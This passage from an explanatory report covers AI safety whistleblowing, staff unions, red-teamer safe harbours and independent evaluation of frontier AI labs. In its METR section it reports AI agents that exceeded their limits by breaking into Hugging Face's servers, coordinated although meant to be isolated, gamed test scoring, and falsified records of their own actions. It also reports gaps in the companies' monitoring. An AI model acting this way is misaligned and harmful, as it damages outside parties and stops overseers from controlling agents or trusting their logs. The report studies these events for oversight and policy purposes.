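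Beri and Baker suggest the office could include an advisory service to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. This would be particularly useful in California, where an employee has to know whether they are "covered", whether the company's promise is in its legal framework and whether a danger could hurt more than 50 people. Charities such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative already arrange free legal and technical advice. A government adviser could explain the law with more authority, but many employees would want a promise of confidentiality before describing their case to the agency that might investigate it.

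## What has happened when AI company staff raised safety concerns

The best-known safety disputes between AI companies and their staff took place mostly outside formal reporting channels. They involved exit contracts, dismissals, petitions and a union drive. In most, staff wanted something whistleblower law rarely provides, such as the freedom to criticise their employer in public, talk to outside experts or refuse a project.

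### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. OpenAI could also exclude them from the occasional sales in which staff sold their equity for cash.

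Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned that April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. He refused to sign, even though he risked losing equity he valued at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Under SB 53, a developer now risks less than that for a single breach of its framework.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. Even if OpenAI never used the clause, as Altman said, the threat of losing equity could still keep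 former employees quiet.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to promise:

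- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay that staff had already earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

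OpenAI had already met much of the first request. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. The policy OpenAI published that October confirms that staff can report to government agencies. SB 53's anonymous internal channel has since met part of the second request. The fourth request is largely unmet, because the law seldom protects people who go public.

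It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because press coverage of the exit agreements had embarrassed OpenAI before the letter appeared, and legislators had other reasons to act.

After the change at OpenAI, restrictions on what staff could say remained at Google DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a researcher there, resigned because she thought the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the staff, reports that she then published her employment agreement, which barred researchers from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration over such restrictions at the London office.

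According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires. Researchers want it to change the old contracts too, and by December the company was considering it. Their request is reasonable even if Google has never enforced the clause. Someone deciding whether to speak has to consider that future managers might enforce it, and only a written release removes that risk.

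### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate. About a month after METR published its findings, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of other outlets' coverage. The Journal reported that the case concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October, the three researchers denied any misconduct in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies.

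OpenAI replied on X the next day. It said of the dismissed researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not give details of what each person had done.

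The researchers gave three different accounts of what lay behind the dismissals:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He also said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
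- Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error at OpenAI, and that she reported this within minutes.

The details about Wang and the quotation from Balesni come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. It is advocacy by people who help AI whistleblowers, but on these points it reports what the researchers themselves said.

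OpenAI and the three researchers agree that the company investigated and dismissed them, and that it had brought in METR. They disagree about whether the researchers broke company rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports the researchers' view that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

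Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send a document that company rules forbid sharing, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people whose opinions it dislikes. Wang's account doesn't fit the simplest version of either, because it concerns an internal email rather than a conversation with an outside group.

Koch and his co-authors say that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it. They point out that the dismissals came two days after the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the company had authorised these disclosures. Better evidence would include the written policies, the messages in question,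 the instructions Korbak received about METR, and how OpenAI had handled similar lapses by staff who did not work on safety, but none of this is public.

In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had checked a planning document about safety for sensitive material, then shared it with three outside researchers to get their comments. OpenAI considered part of it confidential. Safety researchers often need outside advice, so disputes like this will recur unless companies define in advance what staff may share.

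Whistleblower law offers little protection for talking to METR. METR is a private organisation, so these conversations would probably not count as protected reports under SB 53. If the researchers had also reported a breach internally, they could argue that the internal report was the real reason for their dismissal.

The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals left former colleagues "afraid to speak". Nobody outside the company can measure this fear, but it is plausible even if OpenAI's findings are correct. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid permitted conversations with evaluators as well as forbidden ones. An evaluator might then never learn about a document it should have requested, even if the company provides everything it asks for.

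*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had written to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's pause on models in place until independent oversight existed. The letter puts political pressure on the company but has no legal force, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the dismissals.

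### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The three researchers had to confront their employer with little public support from colleagues. A much larger group of AI staff had spoken out together that summer, but on an issue where few of them disagreed with their managers.

On 28 July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. One of their main worries was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

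The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many signatories wanted the option of a pause rather than an actual pause. They also wanted a neutral body that could verify a slowdown.

What a petition asks for greatly affects who will sign it, as a comparison with the 2024 letter shows. "A Right to Warn" asked AI companies to give up power over their staff. It had 13 signatories, and all those still at OpenAI signed anonymously. More than 1,200 people signed a request to the government that some of their own bosses supported. That number is good evidence of widespread concern about the pace of AI development, but it does little to show that staff feel free to contradict management.

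The statement also did not address whether companies were keeping their existing promises. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed whether the breach crossed that threshold, but said it had deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it. A petition asking OpenAI to publish its assessment against the threshold would have helped enforce a specific commitment, though fewer executives would probably have signed it.

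### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Unlike a petition, a recognised union lets staff keep negotiating. Staff at Google DeepMind in London began organising after February 2025, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. They object in particular to agreements with the US and Israeli militaries.

In May 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) says their demands include a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body. The 98% covers only union members who voted, so Google's statement to Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise at that stage was also accurate.

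Google declined to voluntarily recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, but offered talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. Reuters reported that this opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides recognition disputes.

Google DeepMind staff sought a UK union ballot on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that management had refused to negotiate and had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

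The application is for the committee to confirm that the unions have enough support to trigger a ballot. On 1 December, Steinhorn said the vote was still to come, and no date for it was public. DeepMind's staff therefore do not yet have a recognised union.

The recognition process became significantly easier for unions on 6 April 2026, according to *Lowering the bar*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. By Steinhorn's account, the DeepMind unions now need only more votes in favour than against. The old rules also required support from at least 40% of the bargaining unit, the group of staff for whom the union would negotiate. Another new law gives unions access to workplaces, and Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported that Google would let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices.

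The process can still be slow. In May 2025 the CWU applied for recognition at a single Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to recognition.

#### How many people the union would cover

Fortune reports around 1,000 staff, while the CWU refers to more than 1,000 workers at the London offices. WIRED reports roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the whole London office. Some of the difference may come from rounding or from whether the count includes staff outside product work.

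The committee can settle this when it fixes the bargaining unit. The unit can be disputed separately, as happened at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. In Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the union explains that the two sides could not agree on the position of managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing on whom the union would represent. At DeepMind, the choice of unit could determine whether the union speaks for the people who run safety tests as well as those who build products.

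#### Whether staff can bargain over projects

DeepMind's management argues that staff can negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts the company accepts or which technologies they work on. When it refused to recognise the unions in May, it described their request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The unions used almost the same words in Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*.

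Management is largely right about what the law can force it to discuss. If the committee orders recognition, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and anything further depends on agreement. But a union can still ask for more, and a company that fears losing its researchers may agree. A right to refuse certain projects would be easier to obtain than a veto over contracts, because it could become a term of each person's employment.

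Computer Weekly reports that staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to greatly improve products such as the Gemini assistant. British law protects strikers only if the dispute mainly concerns matters such as their own terms and conditions. A strike for a contractual right of refusal would have a better claim to that protection than a strike against a military contract itself.

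None of the main demands concerns DeepMind's safety framework. A union could add one, such as a demand that an elected staff representative see capability test results before a release. Recognition would also let the unions appoint safety representatives under existing British rules, but those representatives deal with workplace health and safety, not with what a model might do to the public.

### What American law protects

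Most staff at the leading American developers would have to organise under a different law, the National Labor Relations Act, which gives private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. The Act doesn't cover independent contractors or supervisors, so it excludes many red-teamers hired from outside and could exclude researchers who manage others.

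The Act protects collective action connected with the employees' own working lives. It would probably protect ten engineers who objected to having to work nights to retest a classifier, but it might not protect them if they objected only that a weakened classifier endangered the public.

Two older decisions show which kinds of employee criticism US labour law protects. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their dispute over working terms. In 2007 the National Labor Relations Board considered letters that school bus drivers had sent to a school district about a rival contractor. It protected drivers who wrote about their pay and conditions, but not those who wrote mainly about children's safety.

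AI staff could therefore strengthen their position by showing a genuine connection between a safety concern and their own work, for instance by objecting to an order to sign off a test they considered invalid. Where a developer has broken its framework, California's whistleblower law is a firmer basis for a complaint because it doesn't require the employee to be personally affected.

American employers must bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but they can usually refuse to negotiate over which products to make. If a union at a US developer wanted to delay a model, it would face much the same obstacle as DeepMind's staff. The union could more easily demand rules on dismissal. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, while union contracts commonly require a good reason and let an independent arbitrator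 review it. Such a contract could have forced OpenAI to show an arbitrator the policies and messages behind its three dismissals.

### Whether unions would make AI development safer

AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because so few people can do their jobs. The DeepMind staff Steinhorn interviewed said managers worry about losing people and have made no layoffs in years. New recruits also take time to learn systems that change quickly. Liguori argued that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need constant maintenance.

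A union would also make it harder for a company to single out the person who raised a concern. On a small team, where anonymity gives little protection, the union could raise the problem as part of a general request for test results. The earlier evidence on complaints from unionised American workplaces supports this, but those workers were mostly reporting dangers they faced themselves, not risks to strangers, which AI staff would often be reporting.

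Staff pressure has changed company policy before. Google withdrew from Maven, a US military AI project, in 2019 after employees protested. But the project continued without Google, and Computer Weekly cites reports that the US military has used it for targeting in the war with Iran. Alphabet later dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, which shows how easily a company can reverse a concession that exists only as a policy. A union agreement might last longer, although in Britain such agreements are not legally binding unless they include a written provision making them so. Staff would be better off having the important terms written into their individual contracts.

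The main reason for doubt is that many AI employees own shares in their company and would lose money if safety work delayed a product. If an engineer had $2 million in shares and a delayed release lowered their value by 2%, the engineer would lose $40,000. In the earlier invented example, each person's share of the benefit from a repaired safeguard was one dollar. A union that faithfully represented its members' financial interests might therefore press for a faster release.

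In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed that collective action can strengthen a chief executive and weaken the board meant to put the company's mission ahead of profit. The board, which ran the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, had dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he returned within days. The crisis had put at risk a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, but money was probably not the only motive. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board had explained its decision poorly.

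Employees may also trust their leaders. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were more devoted to their founder and mission than staff elsewhere, though some of them had begun to support organising. This is the impression of a competitor's employee, but at any company that people join because they believe in it, members of a staff body may think management is already careful and so not look hard for broken promises.

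Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% of workers in other jobs. She suggests that layoffs, job insecurity and workplace surveillance are making more technology workers interested in unions. Workers who join to protect their jobs and working conditions may not want to use their bargaining power on model safety.

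That bargaining power may also shrink. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase. If AI also takes over more research, a strike will stop less of the work. DeepMind's organisers conclude that they should unionise now, before companies can argue that researchers are replaceable. An agreement made while staff are scarce could preserve some influence, but only until the company is free to renegotiate it.

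Besides affecting strikes, automation reduces the number of people who could notice that someone has shortened a test or relaxed a safeguard, because software does work that a team of engineers used to do. A union can protect workers who notice such changes, but it cannot make up for the loss of those whose jobs were automated.

A union seems more likely to help people report a broken commitment than to make a company accept a costly delay. Nearly every member benefits from protection against unfair dismissal, whatever they think about AI risk, but members would disagree about a delay. The union drive at DeepMind has not yet tested either possibility.

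### Concerns that never become public

These disputes all became public because staff and management failed to resolve them privately or because someone wanted publicity, so they are weak evidence of how companies usually treat concerns.

Suppose staff at each of two companies raise 100 safety concerns in a year. Managers at the first company fix 95, and two of the remaining five reach the press. Managers at the second fix 20 and persuade or frighten staff into dropping 78, and the last two reach the press. A newspaper reader would see two scandals at each company and might think the companies equally responsive.

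Public disputes can make a company seem better or worse at handling safety concerns than it is. OpenAI may deal promptly with many concerns that nobody outside hears about. A company with no public disputes may have better managers, or its staff may be more afraid to speak out. Private settlements make this harder to judge, because a former employee who has agreed to confidentiality cannot explain what happened.

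To tell the two companies apart, an outsider would need to know how many concerns staff raised, how many led to a change, how long that took, and whether the people who raised them still worked there a year later. SB 53 requires companies to give their directors reports on staff concerns, but not to publish those reports. The Attorney General's annual summaries will leave out concerns that never reach the state, whether a manager resolved them quickly or suppressed them.

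## Red-teamers, outside evaluators and affected users

People outside an AI company can also discover that it has broken a commitment, and they have no job there to lose. But the company largely controls what they can find out. It decides which models a red-teamer may attack, which records an evaluator may read and how much the public learns about its tests.

### The terms red-teamers work under

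Red-teamers whom a developer hires or invites may get to test a model before release, but they usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first vetted tester who found a general way past the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent. Testers had to sign an agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found. Keeping the method secret made sense, because someone could have used it to get help with a weapon, but the agreement also stopped testers from telling the public whether the safeguard had failed.

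Someone with an ordinary account has to accept the company's terms of service instead of signing such an agreement. These terms commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and the company may suspend an account that looks like an attacker's. The film artist Reid Southen lost his account with Midjourney, an image generator, after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films. He and Gary Marcus described this in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024).

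Account suspensions make it especially hard to detect a weakened safeguard, because detecting one takes many attempts. Suppose a classifier used to miss 1% of attacks and misses 3% after retraining. A single successful attack reveals little, since both versions let some through. Over 1,000 attempts, the old version would miss about 10 and the new one about 30, which is too large a difference to be chance. Over 50 attempts, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 1.5, which are too close to distinguish. A company that suspends accounts after 50 attacks would therefore prevent the comparison, even if it only meant to stop criminals.

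### Safe harbours and flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers to make two promises to people who test models in good faith. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting problems, and a technical safe harbour would be a promise not to suspend their accounts. Several companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because the company chose who took part.

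The technical promise is harder to keep, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a university or another independent body could vet researchers in advance. Companies could also give reasons for each suspension and let people appeal. Vetting is better for a test that needs a thousand attempts, since an appeal might take weeks and the company could change the model in the meantime.

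A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, addressed how testers report the flaws they find. Software companies have long had routines for receiving reports of security holes, but many AI flaws, such as dangerous advice, are not security holes in the usual sense. The paper proposed a standard report form that would record the system and version tested and how to reproduce the problem. It also called for developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them, and for a central body to pass reports on to other developers, because a method that defeats one company's model often works on others.

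Such a report would help a regulator even if the developer did nothing about it. The regulator could later use a dated record of how a particular version behaved as a baseline, which it would otherwise lack, for comparison with a weakened version.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic reward people for reporting some safety flaws, but the companies choose which safeguards people may test and often who may test them. In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, though each company decides whether to offer it.

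The EU's Code of Practice contains the most substantial promise. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data or endangering the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise covers only evaluators accepted for this access under criteria the company itself publishes, so it would not have protected someone like Southen.

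California has no equivalent. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should govern frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended whistleblower protections, safe harbours for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm after release. SB 53 included versions of the whistleblower protections and the reporting system but no safe harbour, so red-teamers in California still depend on each company's terms.

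### Checking a company against its framework

An evaluator with access to the company's records could learn whether a classifier had got worse without attacking it repeatedly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that developers bring in an independent party to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Such a review would not cover whether the framework is strict enough.

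The reviewer can first turn each promise into a control, a specific procedure that someone can check. For example, Anthropic has promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation. The control might require a named team to test every new version and the first generation on the same set of attacks, and to keep the results. The reviewer then asks for the results for each version released that year. If any are missing, the company has failed the check, even if the classifier later turns out to be as robust as promised.

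In the "minimalist" version of the review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm checks sources such as public documents and organisation charts, the company announces that a review took place, and no release has to wait for the findings. A company that wrote a good policy and ignored it could pass. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and technical experts also examine internal reports, interview staff and inspect the company's systems every 12 months. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Only a review with access to internal records would be likely to find the missing comparison.

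Deeper access costs more and creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year across all those companies, so any one review probably carries little risk. But the theft of a frontier model's weights could do far more damage than most of these incidents. The usual precautions are to log which files reviewers open and to divide sensitive material among them.

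### Why interviewed staff may hold back

A reviewer can learn from interviews which records to request, but Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves. They have good reason to, because the company hires the reviewer and its managers and directors generally receive the detailed report. On a small team, a manager could guess who had mentioned a missing test. Staff may also be unsure what they are allowed to reveal, particularly since OpenAI dismissed a researcher over how he had communicated with an evaluator.

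On the other hand, Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers. Both reactions are plausible. An engineer may find it easier to answer a stranger's direct question than to raise a problem with the boss, as long as nobody can trace the answer. A reviewer could make answering safer by asking several teams the same questions and then requesting the same records from each. The reviewer could then cite a record without revealing who had pointed to it.

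### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face, and they did so while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. The investigators were two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

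OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They seem to have attacked the site mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

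The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. They saw no case in which an agent used it to hide a larger scheme, but could not rule one out. This is a problem for anyone checking a developer's compliance from its logs, because the system under investigation may be able to change them.

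#### What the investigators could see

OpenAI first invited the team for two days and gave it about 285 transcripts. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

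In the OpenAI inquiry, the outside investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each set of data. METR had earlier said that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reported. In this inquiry, METR had most of the transcripts and the interviews, but it could not run every model or search the training data.

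The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors and expected that others remained. They didn't notice any lies in the model's analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some figures. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where the report notes otherwise.

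#### What they were not asked

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents, such as what they did, why, and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI added a question about whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. None of the seven questions concerned whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework. The inquiry produced a detailed account of the incident but could not establish whether the company had broken a commitment or fixed the cause.

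METR also had a reason to be gentle. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge, with unusual frankness, that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The pressure exists even without bribery or friendship, because an evaluator with no legal right of entry can do its work only if the company lets it return.

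### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on models that might act against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages from the review or block its publication but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

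Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably correct that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they based this more on the limits of what the models could do than on the company's safeguards and training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out. Because of these, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

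Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. METR could correct that impression in general terms without publishing the examples. This was useful to the public, but it depended on Anthropic showing METR unflattering material and then not using its veto.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that automates research. But it thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding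 depended significantly on what was removed.

| | OpenAI inquiry, August | Anthropic review, October | Anthropic review, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main material | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, talks with nine researchers | Internal Risk Report only | Private Risk Report and extensive other data |
| Company's control over publication | Could redact | Could redact or block | Could redact |
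| Finding | How and why agents attacked Hugging Face | Risk probably low, but evidence weak | Risk low, but warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| Power to order changes | None | None | None |

METR could publish its disagreement over the threshold but could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed. Its findings can influence customers, regulators and Anthropic's directors, but any of them may ignore the findings.

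### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

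*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outsiders used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face attack came from models still under development. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on procedures that a test of the final model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

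An evaluator who stays for months might also get more candid answers, as the organisers at Yank Sing did once they had earned the workers' trust. But long contact increases the risk of capture.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Independence is harder to maintain when that company also pays the evaluator. In September Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what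 these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Giving evaluators access may achieve little on its own. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed the importance of evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. New York State's safety committees had the same problem when repairs were expensive.

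### Where affected users can complain

Hugging Face had no role in OpenAI's tests, but it noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. People and organisations harmed by AI can therefore supply information that the developer lacks. But most are private individuals, who can't phone the developer's security team and have to find an authority that will listen.

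#### California's incident reports

Under SB 53, anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Act's definition excludes most of what users experience. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, so it would count only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Victims can describe the damage but can't usually know whether the model deceived its developer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it that August.

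From 2027 the Office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Since it is not required to review reports from the public, a user's report might not be reflected in the summary.

#### The European routes

Anyone who suspects a breach of the EU's AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow the rules. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work but need not open a case. This route suits complaints about a particular product, such as a recruitment tool. Only businesses that build their own systems on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain to the European AI Office about the model's developer. A bank that built its customer service system on such a model would have this right, but its customers would not.

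The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must give reasons, and the Commission can then demand documents or test the model itself. If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

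Users can't issue an alert, but they could send evidence to a panel member. A hundred similar complaints from different countries might persuade an expert that a model had a serious flaw, although no single complaint would. The panel could also turn a user's description of harm into the technical case that the AI Office needs.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

American consumers can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC enters complaints in a database that other law enforcers can search, but it doesn't resolve individual cases. WIRED obtained about 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT and reported in October 2025 that most concerned ordinary matters, such as difficulty cancelling a subscription. A handful described delusions or other severe psychological harm. Such complaints could alert officials to a dangerous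 product, but they are unlikely to mention a safety framework.

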